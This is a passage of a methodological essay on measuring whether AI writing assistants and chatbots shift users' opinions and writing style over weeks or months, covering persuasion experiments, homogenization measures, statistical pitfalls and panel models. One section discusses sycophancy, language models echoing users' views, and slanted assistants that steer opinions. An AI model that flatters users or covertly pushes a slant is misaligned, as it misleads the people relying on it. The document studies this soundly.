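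The effects of AI dialogues fade at different rates. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that a dialogue meant to increase intellectual humility had the same effect after 14 days as at the end of the session. Changes in conspiracy beliefs don't always last. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested dialogues in the days after two shootings and found effects on other conspiracy beliefs one to two months later in only some analyses. Changes in party feelings and political attitudes may fade faster than changes in a belief about one past event, because news and conversation keep influencing them. If so, changes in opinion about a traffic charge under public debate would fade more like changes in political attitudes than like changes in conspiracy beliefs.

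### Why a persuasive conversation is a different exposure

In the experiment on conspiracy theories, the researchers told the AI what each person believed and why, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" that person. Each person spent several minutes considering its replies on a single subject. The participants also knew that they were talking to an AI, though Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that such dialogues work even when people believe the AI is human.

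Someone using the imaginary e-mail assistant is trying to finish a memo, usually about something other than traffic charges. The suggestions that do concern the charges are a few words long and contain little evidence. A conversation may therefore have a larger immediate effect on an opinion, and its detailed facts may help the change last. Suggestions have other advantages in changing opinions, because users see them every working day, seldom notice a slant, and include them in messages sent under their own names.

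The available comparisons don't show whether conversation or autocomplete has more influence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a static AI message. In the experiment on standardized testing, autocomplete was more persuasive than a static list. Nobody has compared conversation and autocomplete directly on the same topic over the same period.

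The autocomplete experiments deliberately used a strong slant to find out whether influence was possible. If influence grew in proportion to the slant, an assistant that favoured one side in 55 of every 100 relevant suggestions would have a much smaller effect. Its slant could also go unnoticed for longer. Experiments with several strengths of slant would be needed to show how the effect changes.

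### Assistants that echo their users

In the experiments described so far, the assistant had one position and drew everyone towards it, which would make users' opinions more alike. Language models also tend to agree with what a user has written, which researchers call sycophancy. An assistant that gave every user arguments for the view they already held could push groups further apart. Even an assistant with a fixed slant may influence some people more than others, since participants in the social media experiment accepted more suggestions when they seemed to share the assistant's view.

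In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues looked for such a pattern in 6.88 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors on Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each text from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those of Democrats and Republicans in Congress. They compared the change around ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the change around the same date a year earlier.

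After the release, comments by liberal authors became more liberal and those by conservative authors more conservative, each by about 0.003 points. Scores are so close together that a shift of this size would move a side's median comment into its most extreme 30 percent. Comments also became slightly less toxic. Replies that looked AI-assisted leaned towards the position of the post they answered, which reinforced agreement within a political side more than it softened disagreement between sides.

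The evidence that AI is the cause is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Wang and colleagues could not observe who used ChatGPT, so they used a detector and labelled as AI-assisted the 30 percent of comments it scored least likely to be human. Three of the four three-month periods in the sample came before ChatGPT's release, yet the detector gave the average comment only a 28.6 percent probability of being human, so it must have misjudged many human comments.

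Regression to the mean could also have produced some of the apparent polarization. Wang and colleagues classified authors as liberal or conservative from their comments between June and December 2021, a period that includes the autumn months of the comparison year. Authors who sounded unusually partisan that autumn would tend to sound more moderate afterwards. If this made the comparison year drift towards the centre, a year with no change would look polarized by comparison. The effect would be largest for authors with few comments, whose averages are noisiest, and the reported polarization was concentrated among less active authors. Wang and colleagues found no polarization when they tested earlier, made-up release dates, but these tests do not remove the overlap between the classification period and the comparison year.

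Even if AI did make the comments more partisan, Wang and colleagues say that this would not show a change in the authors' beliefs.

### Telling convergence from reinforcement

To separate the two, researchers need each person's attitude before use and again later, on an unassisted test. They can then fit a line in each randomized group,

Y = a + b·S + error,

where S is a person's starting attitude and Y the later one. If b is smaller with the assistant than without it, people who began far apart have moved closer together. A larger b means reinforcement. If b is the same in both groups and only a differs, everyone has shifted by a similar amount.

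Suppose two office workers start at 20 and 80 on the scale for the traffic charge. An assistant that moved each a tenth of the way towards 75 would leave them at 25.5 and 79.5, shrinking the gap between them from 60 to 54 points. An assistant that moved each a tenth further from the midpoint of 50 would leave them at 17 and 83, widening the gap to 66. Regression to the mean usually keeps b below 1 even without an assistant, so researchers must compare the assistant group's b with the control group's rather than with 1.

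Researchers also need to measure the spread of opinion within each camp, because an assistant that echoes its users could make supporters of the charge more alike in their views while moving them further from opponents. Records of the suggestions would show whether supporters and opponents received the same arguments, which would help explain the result. The most direct test would randomly assign people to an assistant that has a fixed slant, echoes their views, or stays neutral.

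### From one session to months of use

One-session experiments show that a strongly slanted assistant can shift people's opinions. Months of use can shift them further only if part of each session's effect lasts until the next session and later sessions keep adding to it. How large the combined effect can become depends on how fast each session's effect fades, which no one has measured for autocomplete.

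Repetition increases bias in some laboratory tasks. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged on 300 trials whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer each time. Their own judgements became more biased. But people rarely have firm prior views about unfamiliar faces, and they don't learn about them from other sources between trials.

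Studies of slanted media have examined longer exposure to real political messages, with mixed results. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites Foos and Bischof's study of English tabloids and Euroscepticism as evidence of long-term influence on attitudes. But *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) reports that Broockman and Kalla found partisan television affected knowledge and short-term opinions but not long-term attitudes. Readers and viewers don't write the messages themselves, so the self-persuasion that may drive the autocomplete effect is largely absent.

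The few experiments that repeat AI use over weeks have mostly measured outcomes other than opinions. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), for example, measured how accurately people judged misinformation. A long-term experiment on slanted writing help would have to assign people to a slanted or a neutral assistant for months of ordinary work, and survey them both on days when they had not used it and after they stopped using it altogether. A cheaper step would be to repeat the existing one-session experiments and follow up with the participants a day, a week and a month later.

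## Choosing measures that can show a change in the person

### The unassisted test

In the autocomplete experiments, participants answered the attitude survey without the assistant, so the answers were their own. A study of drift needs to test writing the same way, and over a longer period. Before anyone uses the assistant, all participants take an unassisted test, in which they write something or answer a survey without it. This gives a baseline. One group then works with the assistant for a time, while a comparison group works without it or with a neutral version. Both groups repeat the test at the end of this period and again some weeks later.

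The test right after exposure picks up lasting changes, but it also picks up the effects of tiredness, phrases still fresh in memory and the awkwardness of losing a familiar tool. If former users write worse at first but recover within weeks of staying off the assistant, the early result probably reflected a temporary disruption. A difference that remains at the later test is better evidence of a lasting change.

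In the example of the imaginary e-mail assistant, office workers could write two short memos without its help in week 0, again on the day after their last use in week 26, and again in week 30. One memo would be about the traffic charge and the other about a subject on which the assistant has no slant. Arguing for a view can change the writer's own attitude, so the attitude survey should come before the memos.

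### A week with ChatGPT and a month without it

The seven-day experiment at Peking University came close to this design. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave 61 students two creative tasks a day. The students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick, and then unlimited time to propose new features for a product. Everyone worked alone on days 1 and 7. On days 2 to 6, 31 randomly chosen students had ChatGPT and the other 30 continued alone. On day 30, the students listed uses for a sponge without help.

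The table shows results for the listing task. Raters scored the novelty of each idea without knowing which group the student was in. Similarity measures how close in meaning a group's answers are, and a higher value means the answers are more alike.

| Day | ChatGPT group had access | Novelty, control group | Novelty, ChatGPT group | Similarity, control group | Similarity, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
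| 1 | no | 7.50 | 8.78 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 6 | yes | 14.80 | 39.84 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 7 | no | 13.02 | 17.60 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 | no | 2.40 | 2.56 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The ChatGPT group's lead in novelty fell from 25 points on day 6 to less than 5 on day 7, so most of the advantage disappeared when the group worked without ChatGPT. The group's unassisted score doubled between days 1 and 7. Without the control group, whose score rose by 74 percent over the same days, that increase would look like learning.

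Liu and colleagues conclude that creativity returned to baseline, but 61 students are too few to show that it returned fully. The remaining gap on day 7 is about half a standard deviation (p = 0.053), and a study of this size would miss a true difference that large about half the time. They also describe all the day-7 differences in creativity as insignificant, although one of their tables lists p = 0.021 for the usefulness of the product proposals, in favour of the former ChatGPT users.

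The results for novelty on day 30 are also inconsistent. The text reports no significant difference, but one table gives a difference of 3.69 points (p = 0.038) and another gives nearly equal scores of 2.40 and 2.56. Those two scores are probably averages per idea, while the p-value compares totals per student. Former ChatGPT users covered 5.39 categories of use on average and the control group 4.27. Multiplying each score by its group's count gives a difference of 3.55, close to the reported 3.69. If this explanation is right, the former users had more ideas, but their ideas were about as novel as the control group's.

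Similarity is the main evidence for carryover in this experiment. The gap between the groups was 0.03 on day 7 and 0.06 on day 30, and Liu and colleagues conclude that homogenization persists without ChatGPT. But the day-30 result comes from a single object, and similarity depends heavily on the object. In the control group, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 during the week. Another of their measures, the spread of ideas on a two-dimensional map, shows no convergence on day 7 (standard deviation 0.38 in the ChatGPT group and 0.37 in the control group) but does on day 30 (0.32 and 0.39).

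### Other unassisted tests

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025) tested more people after a much shorter exposure. In their first experiment, 460 people listed uses for three objects. Some worked alone, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, and some saw seven general strategies for finding ideas. After a one-minute computer game, everyone listed uses for a new object without help. People who had seen strategies were now less original than those who had always worked alone (p = 0.009), and each person's ideas were less varied (p = 0.017). People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from the control group on either measure.

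This suggests that a way of approaching a task can carry over even when specific ideas do not. An unassisted test should therefore include both new topics, to detect transferred habits, and topics from the exposure period, to detect remembered arguments.

In the second experiment, 640 people looked for a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". When they later worked alone, those who had received hints in earlier rounds solved 10.6 percentage points fewer problems than the control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.7 to 18.6. The interval is probably too narrow. The analysis has 1,256 residual degrees of freedom, almost two per person, so it seems to have treated each person's two test problems as independent.

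Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue from reading the longer guidance could explain the poorer results. A test given one minute later cannot separate fatigue from carryover. They also did not measure participants' unassisted creativity beforehand, so they could not check that the groups started out equally creative.

Testing people a week after they use AI removes the problem of fatigue. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which 211 students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. A randomly chosen group could use AI. About a week later, 204 of the students wrote another essay on the same topic without AI. Those who had been allowed AI the first time scored 0.30 SD higher than the others for writing style and clarity, and 0.26 SD higher for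 relevance, so the effect that remains after people use AI can be an improvement.

The experiment also shows that assisted text can be a misleading measure of skill. Among students who mainly had AI do the work for them, access to AI raised overall essay quality by 0.54 SD in the first session but by only 0.02 SD a week later. Students chose how to use the AI, so the type of use may not have caused this pattern. Still, anyone who graded only the first essays would have credited these students with a skill they did not have.

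Contractor and Reyes conclude that style differences came from AI text in the essays rather than from lasting changes in how students write. This is supported by a detector that flagged 12.3 percentage points more text as AI-generated in the AI group's first essays than in the control group's, but no more in the second. A difference in the second essays would have suggested secret AI use or a habit of writing like the AI. Length, readability and vocabulary provide weaker evidence because they did not differ significantly between the groups even in the one session with AI.

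Asking people whether they have changed can't replace testing them. Access to AI raised the students' immediate test scores by 0.27 SD, but it raised their ratings of their own knowledge by only 0.02 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

### Measuring style

The simplest measures of style count words. One of them, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words in a text by its total number of words. The ratio falls as texts get longer, because writers repeat common words. If the first 100 words of a memo include 70 different ones, the ratio is 0.70. If the next 100 add only 45 new ones, the ratio for the whole memo is 115 / 200 = 0.575, although the style has not changed. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing the same number of words from each text. If they do not, it will appear as a strong correlation between text length and vocabulary scores within the control group.

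Researchers can also count marker words, which language models use more often than people do. Besides "delve" and "meticulous", Axios lists "boast" and "comprehend". Most 200-word memos contain none of these, so researchers need many texts per person to detect a change. Published lists also go out of date as models change and as people learn to avoid the best-known words. Researchers could make a better list by comparing the study assistant's suggestions with the participants' baseline memos. If the control group's use of these words rises as fast as the assistant group's, the cause is probably a background trend.

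To compare meaning, researchers often use embeddings. A language model converts each text into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists, treated as arrows A and B:

cos θ = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, and the denominator is the product of the two arrows' lengths. For example, if a model produces only two numbers per text and turns one memo into (3, 4) and another into (4, 3), the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each arrow has a length of 5, so their similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96. A third memo at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 to the first.

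Words and meanings can change in different directions. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, describes writing styles that became more similar without a change in overall meaning. An embedding that mostly reflects meaning could miss this. In college applicants' statements, the words became more varied while the ideas became less varied. According to *Creative link between words and ideas weakening AI era*, raters found the statements from after ChatGPT's release more creative, and the more varied words explained this, so ratings of creativity are a poor way to detect convergence.

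Because so many measures are available, researchers should choose one before they see the data, based on the change they expect. For the e-mail assistant, a measure of sentence structure and wording would suit a claim about style, and a count of the arguments in each memo would suit a claim about ideas. Researchers who try ten measures and report only the one that changed will often find convergence by chance. They should suspect chance when a result appears on only one of several similar measures.

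### Keeping the topic constant

Similarity depends much more on what people write about than on how they write. Contractor and Reyes found an average similarity of 0.78 between essays that answered the same prompt, 0.71 between essays on the same topic with different prompts, and 0.15 between essays on different topics. Changing the prompt within a topic lowered similarity by 0.07, about as much as the day-30 gap in the Peking experiment, although values from different embedding models are not strictly comparable.

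Ordinary work e-mails are therefore a risky source of data. Suppose one team writes only about carbon capture, while another divides its texts equally between carbon capture and gene editing. With the values from the student essays, the first team's average similarity would be about 0.74 and the second's about 0.45. If the first team also used an assistant, the assistant would look like a powerful cause of homogenization.

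Set tasks solve this, but people who answer the same prompt twice may repeat their first answer. Contractor and Reyes wrote two prompts for each topic and randomly assigned each student one for the first session and the other for the second. They compared essays only within the same group, topic and prompt. A drift study with three tests could give each person three prompts in random order.

Differences in length can also distort measures of similarity. Besides using embeddings, Liu and colleagues counted the character sequences that two answers shared, and longer answers have more chances to share them. The ChatGPT group's count was also higher on day 30, at 2.34 compared with 1.45, but that group had listed more kinds of uses. Limiting each memo to, say, 150 to 200 words would reduce this problem. Researchers can check for any remaining effect by comparing only texts of similar length.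 If the group difference disappears, length was probably responsible.

### Many pairs, few people

If 100 people each write one text, the texts form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, but the study still has only 100 people. Treating the pairs as independent, as Agarwal and colleagues do, greatly overstates the evidence.

Suppose the similarity scores of the pairs have a standard deviation of 0.10. Treating all 4,950 as independent gives the average a standard error, its typical chance error, of 0.10 / √4,950 = 0.0014. But some people write more typical texts than others. If people's average similarity to the rest varies with a standard deviation of 0.04, the standard error is about

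2 × 0.04 / √100 = 0.008,

nearly six times as large. The factor of 2 is there because every pair involves two people. If two groups of 100 differ by 0.01 in average similarity, the first calculation makes the difference five standard errors, which looks overwhelming. The second makes it 0.9, which chance could easily produce.

Liu and colleagues report p ≤ 0.001 for the similarity gap on day 30 but do not explain how they calculated it. Their 61 students form 465 pairs in one group and 435 in the other. If students' average similarities vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap of 0.06 is about 2.3 standard errors, or p ≈ 0.02. With a standard deviation of 0.08, p is about 0.14. The strength of the evidence that homogenization lasted a month therefore depends on this standard deviation, which the paper does not report.

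Analyzing one average per person is better than analyzing pairs, but the averages still depend on each other. Contractor and Reyes calculated each student's average similarity to the others in the same group, topic and prompt, so every essay contributes to all the others' averages. Treating these averages as independent can make the standard error about half what it should be. Contractor and Reyes's main result is unlikely to be a false alarm, since AI access changed similarity by only 0.001, but they may have ruled out moderate effects less firmly than it seems.

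Resampling by person avoids the problem. A computer draws people from each group with replacement until the sample is as large as the group, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all of a person's texts together, leaves out pairs that match a person with a copy of themselves, and recalculates the difference in similarity. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the differences form an approximate confidence interval. In a randomized study, researchers can also shuffle the group labels among people thousands of times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

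Repeating a simulation does not increase the sample size. Kumar and colleagues measured the diversity of a whole group's ideas by drawing seven ideas at a time in 150 simulated runs. If their significance test counted these runs as observations, they could have made almost any difference significant by adding more runs.

Researchers can detect such errors before studying the assistant by randomly splitting the control group in half many times and comparing the halves. A sound test at the 5 percent level gives a significant difference in about 5 percent of the splits, while a test that treats pairs as independent gives one far more often. Precision matters because carryover is likely to be smaller than the convergence in assisted work, which *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* found to average a third of a standard deviation.

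### Measuring beliefs

A single survey question is a noisy measure of an attitude. Someone may answer 60 today and 50 next week without having changed their mind. Asking several questions about the same attitude and averaging the answers reduces this noise.

Suppose people's settled attitudes to the traffic charge have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the random noise in a single answer has a standard deviation of 15. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 15²) = 25, as in the example of the imaginary assistant. Reliability is the share of the variance that reflects settled differences between people, which here is 400 / 625 = 0.64. Averaging the answers to four questions with independent noise halves the standard deviation of the noise to 7.5 points and raises reliability to 0.88.

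Averaging four questions instead of using one helps more when researchers subtract each person's baseline. If attitudes are otherwise stable, the subtraction removes lasting differences between people and leaves only the noise from the two surveys. The standard deviation of that noise is 15 × √2, or about 21 points, with one question and about 10.6 with four. The assistant's effect of 2.5 points is 0.12 of this standard deviation with one question and 0.24 with four, so a study that asks four questions needs only about a quarter as many people. The real gain is smaller, because a bad mood can affect all four answers on the same day. Four near-copies of one question also help less, since people tend to repeat their answers.

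Half of the survey statements should favour the charge and half should oppose it. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and months with an agreeable assistant might strengthen that tendency. If people come to agree more with both "The charge would improve the city" and "The charge would harm the city", they have changed how they answer surveys rather than what they think of the charge.

Control topics can reveal other general changes. The survey could ask about a subject the assistant never discusses, such as the opening hours of public libraries. Suppose support for the traffic charge rises by 4 points among users of the slanted assistant and 1 point among users of a neutral one, while support for longer library hours rises by 2 points in the first group and does not change in the second. The slanted assistant appears to have raised support for the charge by 3 points and for longer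 library hours by 2. Some of the 3 points may therefore reflect a general change, such as more positive answers to any proposal for the city.

A control topic can be too close to the topic being studied or too distant from it. People who come to support the traffic charge may also come to support higher parking fees, so subtracting the change in attitudes to parking would remove part of the real effect. A distant topic avoids this but may not respond to the same news. Researchers can include one of each to see how far an effect spreads. Each subtraction also adds noise, so the main analysis should still compare the groups' attitudes to the charge directly.

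### When a question changes its meaning

The meaning of a question can change over 26 weeks. In week 0, "Should the city charge cars to enter its centre?" may refer to a vague idea. If the city announces a price of 12 euros in week 10, the same question in week 26 refers to a specific plan. People might then answer differently even if their general view of such charges has not changed.

With several questions, researchers can test for this. A common model describes a person's answer to question j as

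X_j = τ_j + λ_j · A + error,

where A is the person's attitude, λ_j is how strongly the question reflects that attitude, and τ_j is the expected answer when A is zero. Researchers fit the model to each survey wave and check whether each question's λ and τ have stayed the same, a property called measurement invariance. If λ has fallen, the question now depends less on the attitude it was meant to measure. If τ has risen, people with the same attitude now give higher answers.

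Such a problem appears when answers to one question change much more than answers to the others. After the price announcement, for example, agreement that the charge "would cost drivers too much" might rise by 15 points while the other answers move by 2. If this happens equally in both groups, comparing the groups largely removes it. If it happens only among users of the slanted assistant, they may have picked up an argument about cost. That would be a real change in one belief, and researchers should report it separately instead of averaging it into a general attitude.

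The model cannot detect a shift that affects every question equally, such as a new tendency to choose extreme answers. To detect such a shift, researchers can ask participants in every wave to rate the view of a fictional person: "Anna would accept a small charge if the money paid for buses. How strongly does she support charging cars?" Anna's description never changes, so a change in her rating suggests that people are using the scale differently. Researchers can also ask 20 participants in week 0, and 20 others in week 26, to explain in their own words what the question means. Comparing their explanations may reveal a new interpretation.

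### Measuring exposure

Researchers also need to know how much each person used the assistant and what it suggested. Surveys are cheap, but people remember some kinds of use better than others. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared survey answers with exported chat histories. Its main comparison used 24 survey respondents who were willing to donate their data and 24 donated histories.

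The survey and the histories roughly agreed on how much people used ChatGPT. Sessions were about equally long, and the survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than appeared in the histories. The two sources disagreed much more on how people used it. The share with paragraph-length prompts was about 54 percentage points higher in the survey, while the share with one-line prompts was about 42 points lower. The histories also covered a median of four types of task, compared with two in the survey. These differences suggest that short exchanges are easy to forget.

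Voncken did not link survey answers to individual histories, so the comparison cannot show whose reports were wrong or by how much. The averages could match even if heavy users reported too little and light users too much. With so few people, differences between the groups may also explain part of the mismatch.

Contractor and Reyes compared students' reports of their AI use with logs from the same students. The logs showed that 57 percent of the students with access to AI had used it to explain concepts, but only 46 percent reported this a week later. The logs also showed more drafting and editing than the students reported. A study of writing that relied on students' reports would therefore miss some of the use that matters most.

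Random errors in reported use make its effect look smaller. If X is true use and e the error in the report, the estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(e)).

Suppose that each additional suggestion a person sees per week moves their attitude by 0.2 points over the study. The true number of suggestions varies between people with a standard deviation of 10, and the reporting error has the same standard deviation. The multiplier is then 100 / 200 = 0.5, so the estimated effect is only 0.1 points. Errors that depend on attitudes are worse, because they can create an effect where none exists. For example, people who have come to like the traffic charge might remember more suggestions in its favour. Researchers can check for both problems even if they collect logs from only a random part of the sample. If attitudes are much more weakly related to reported use than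 to logged use, random errors are a likely cause.

A log should record the exposure that could plausibly change someone. For the e-mail assistant, this means recording how many suggestions about traffic appeared, which side each one favoured, how long it stayed on screen and whether the user accepted or edited it. Recording only the accepted words is not enough, because suggestions may sway even people who reject them. To protect privacy, the program could store this information without storing the e-mails.

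Logs from one program don't record what people use elsewhere. In a randomized study, people in the control group may use a chatbot on their phones, which would shrink the difference between the groups. A short survey about other tools can reveal this. If the groups saw nearly the same number of slanted suggestions, finding no difference in their attitudes is not evidence that the assistant is harmless.

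Some researchers instead infer AI use from the text. ProMarket's *GenAI is already boosting scientific output we should embrace it* (2026) describes a study that identified researchers as AI users if their titles and abstracts contained words that became unusually frequent after 2022. That can work for an outcome such as the number of papers, but it would be circular in a study of style, because people selected for using the same words will write more alike by definition, even if AI has had no effect on them.

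## Panel studies: measuring the same people again without assigning use

A panel study measures the same people several times and lets them decide how much to use an assistant. Researchers can therefore follow ordinary work for a year or more without supplying or withholding software. But users and non-users differ in many other ways, and much of the method deals with those differences.

### Setting up the panel

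Recruitment should begin before people use the assistant heavily. Someone who joins after six months of daily use may already have drifted, so their first score is not a true baseline. If a company plans to switch on the imaginary e-mail assistant in March, researchers could survey its staff in November and February, and every two months after the launch. With two waves (rounds of measurement) before the launch, they can see whether the future users' views were already changing.

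In every wave, participants answer the same attitude questions and write the same kind of memo without the assistant. Researchers also record how much each person has used the assistant since the last wave, preferably from logs. *Characteristics of ChatGPT users from Germany* combines survey answers with web tracking for 1,376 people during ChatGPT's first 11 months. Web tracking can record visits to a chatbot's site, but a study of the e-mail assistant would need logs from the mail program, where the suggestions appear.

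The panel also needs light users or non-users, who show how attitudes change without the assistant, but these people are becoming hard to keep. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a German research institute, surveyed Americans six times at two-month intervals between September 2024 and July 2025 (IWM, *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*). The first wave had 1,007 participants, of whom 76 percent used AI, and the sixth had 514, of whom 89 percent did (Henestrosa 2025, *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*). The number of non-users therefore fell from about 241 to 55. With so few non-users, researchers may have to compare heavy users with light ones, which makes any effect look smaller because both groups have used AI.

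### Comparing changes between groups

Suppose the e-mail assistant has no effect on support for the traffic charge. Its users start 5 points above non-users, perhaps because more of them commute by train. Between the two waves, a report on air pollution raises everyone's support by 3 points.

| | Week 0 | Week 26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 55 | 58 | +3 |
| Non-users | 50 | 53 | +3 |
| Gap | 5 | 5 | 0 |

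A single survey would find a gap of 5 points between the groups in either week, even if nobody had changed their mind. A study that followed only the users would find a rise of 3 points. Both false effects are larger than the 2.5 points that the slanted assistant produces in the running example. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes both:

(58 − 55) − (53 − 50) = 0.

If the assistant had added 2.5 points, its users would have ended at 60.5, and the same calculation would give 2.5. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. To look for homogenization, researchers can compare changes in the groups' standard deviations instead of their means.

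The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. This is doubtful for political views. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found a persistent partisan gap in AI use at work among US employees, with Democrats reporting more use. If 60 percent of the e-mail assistant's users and 40 percent of non-users support a party that endorses the traffic charge, and the endorsement moves the party's supporters by 6 points and nobody else, users will gain 3.6 points on average and non-users 2.4. The comparison will then show an effect of 1.2 points that the assistant did not cause. Comparing users and non-users who support the same party would remove this error.

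Life events are harder to handle because they can change both use and views. Someone who takes a job in the city centre may use the assistant more because they write more e-mails, and may also start commuting by train and become more supportive of the charge. If taking such a job raises support by 10 points, and 20 percent of users but only 5 percent of non-users take one, the false effect is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points. Researchers cannot detect this problem in the waves before the launch, because the job changes happen later. They can ask about new jobs, but they can't anticipate every event of this kind.

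### Fixed-effects models

With more than two waves and varying levels of use, researchers often replace the simple subtraction with a fixed-effects model:

Y_it = a_i + n_t + b·U_it + error.

Here Y_it is person i's attitude in wave t, and U_it is that person's use. The constant a_i absorbs everything about the person that stays the same, such as their upbringing or a lasting party loyalty, and n_t absorbs whatever moves everyone equally in a given wave. The coefficient b measures how much a person's attitude differs between times of higher and lower use. With two waves and use that is either on or off, the model gives the same answer as the table. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) applied a model with person fixed effects to repeated sessions between 24 people and an AI.

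The model assumes that no unmeasured cause changes over time along with use, and that attitudes do not affect later use. The second assumption could fail if people who become more favorable to the traffic charge find the assistant's suggestions more agreeable and use it more.

Slow drift causes a further problem, because the model relates this wave's attitude to this wave's use. A person might see 100 slanted suggestions a month for half a year and then stop. If the shift in attitude lasts, the months without use count as evidence against an effect in the model. Researchers can avoid this error by defining U_it as the total number of suggestions the person has seen so far.

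The result can also be distorted when people start at different times. Suppose the assistant shifts its users' scores by 2.5 points every 26 weeks, and one worker starts in week 0 and another in week 26. Both workers' scores shift by 2.5 points between weeks 26 and 52, so comparing the late starter with the early one over that period shows no effect. A standard fixed-effects model that records use only as "started" or "not started" makes such comparisons automatically. Researchers should instead compare new users only with people who haven't yet started.

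### Cross-lagged models

If use can affect attitudes and attitudes can affect use, researchers may want to estimate both effects at once. The traditional cross-lagged panel model predicts each variable from both variables one wave earlier. Researchers can use it to test, for example, whether use in May predicts attitudes in July among people who had the same attitude in May. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) cites a review of 270 articles in which more than 90 percent of the models for such two-way relations were of this type.

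The traditional model mixes two questions. One is whether people who generally use the assistant more also generally favour the charge more. The other, the only one about change within a person, is whether someone who uses the assistant more than usual later favours the charge more than usual.

The mixture can produce an apparent effect when there is none. Suppose use has no effect on attitudes, and half of the variance in each comes from stable differences between people. These stable parts correlate at 0.5, perhaps because people who like new technology also like road pricing. The other half is random variation, unrelated between the two variables and from wave to wave. The formulas in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model* (Cao, 2026) then give a cross-lagged coefficient of 0.13. People who use the assistant one SD more would seem to become 0.13 SD more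 favourable, a larger effect than the 0.1 SD in the running example. Even if unusually high use made later attitudes slightly less favourable, with a true coefficient of −0.1, the traditional model would give about +0.08.

The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model separates the two questions. It first divides each attitude score into three parts:

Y_it = m_t + s_i + y_it,

where m_t is the average attitude in wave t, s_i is how far the person usually is from the average, and y_it is the departure from that usual level in this wave. It divides use in the same way, with u_it as the departure from the person's usual use. It then predicts departures from earlier departures:

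y_it = p·y_i,t−1 + c·u_i,t−1 + error.

The coefficient p measures how much an unusual attitude persists until the next wave, and c shows whether unusually high use predicts an unusually favourable attitude later. A matching equation predicts use from earlier attitudes. Usami points out that the model assumes people's stable levels are uncorrelated with their departures from those levels.

The model needs at least three waves. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* cites evidence that the model can be unstable in small samples with fewer than four waves, and the study of 24 people did not use the model because its sample was too small. Cao shows that three waves suffice in principle if the coefficients stay constant over time, except when some departure from the usual level persists in full. If an assistant permanently shifts someone's attitude, the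 model cannot distinguish that departure from a stable difference between people. The model is therefore better suited to temporary ups and downs than to a slow change in a person's usual level.

The random-intercept model does not solve the problem of life events either. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out that the model can't account for confounders that change over time. According to *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders*, the model tends to find false cross-lagged effects when a shared, slowly changing factor influences both variables. The job in the city centre is such a factor. If the new worker's e-mail use jumps at once while support for the charge grows over several months of train journeys, higher use will come before the change in attitude without causing it.

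Unlike an experiment, a panel study does not randomly assign who uses the assistant. Researchers using either of these models therefore have to assume that, apart from the factors the model includes, the reasons someone used the assistant more in a particular month are unrelated to their later attitude. More waves make this assumption easier to check but cannot replace random assignment.

### What two American survey panels can show

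IWM recruited its six-wave panel through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. IWM's *Database API Reference* lists repeated scales for attitudes to AI, trust, loneliness, and people's confidence in their own thinking, memory and creativity. Participants also said how much AI help they would want with eight writing tasks, including a work e-mail. The documented scales do not cover views on public policy, and none scores a sample of participants' writing.

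The planned analyses have a similar focus. IWM's *Work packages for the HMC (Human Machine Communication) project* includes a package on whether AI affects frequent users' attitudes and behaviour towards other people, but the topics it describes do not include policy views or writing style. The panel can show whether people who used AI more also came to trust it more or feel less confident without it, but not whether they moved closer to an assistant's opinions or began to write like it.

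The rise in the share of AI users from 76 to 89 percent also shows how attrition can look like change. The share would have risen this much even if nobody in the panel had started or stopped using AI, as long as 60 percent of users and 23 percent of non-users had stayed to the end. Some people probably did start, but IWM's *Data for the HMC (Human Machine Communication) project* notes that many non-users remained non-users. The survey also removed some non-users, because IWM's questionnaire *AI Trends_Wave5* ends without payment for anyone who neither uses AI nor is open to using it.

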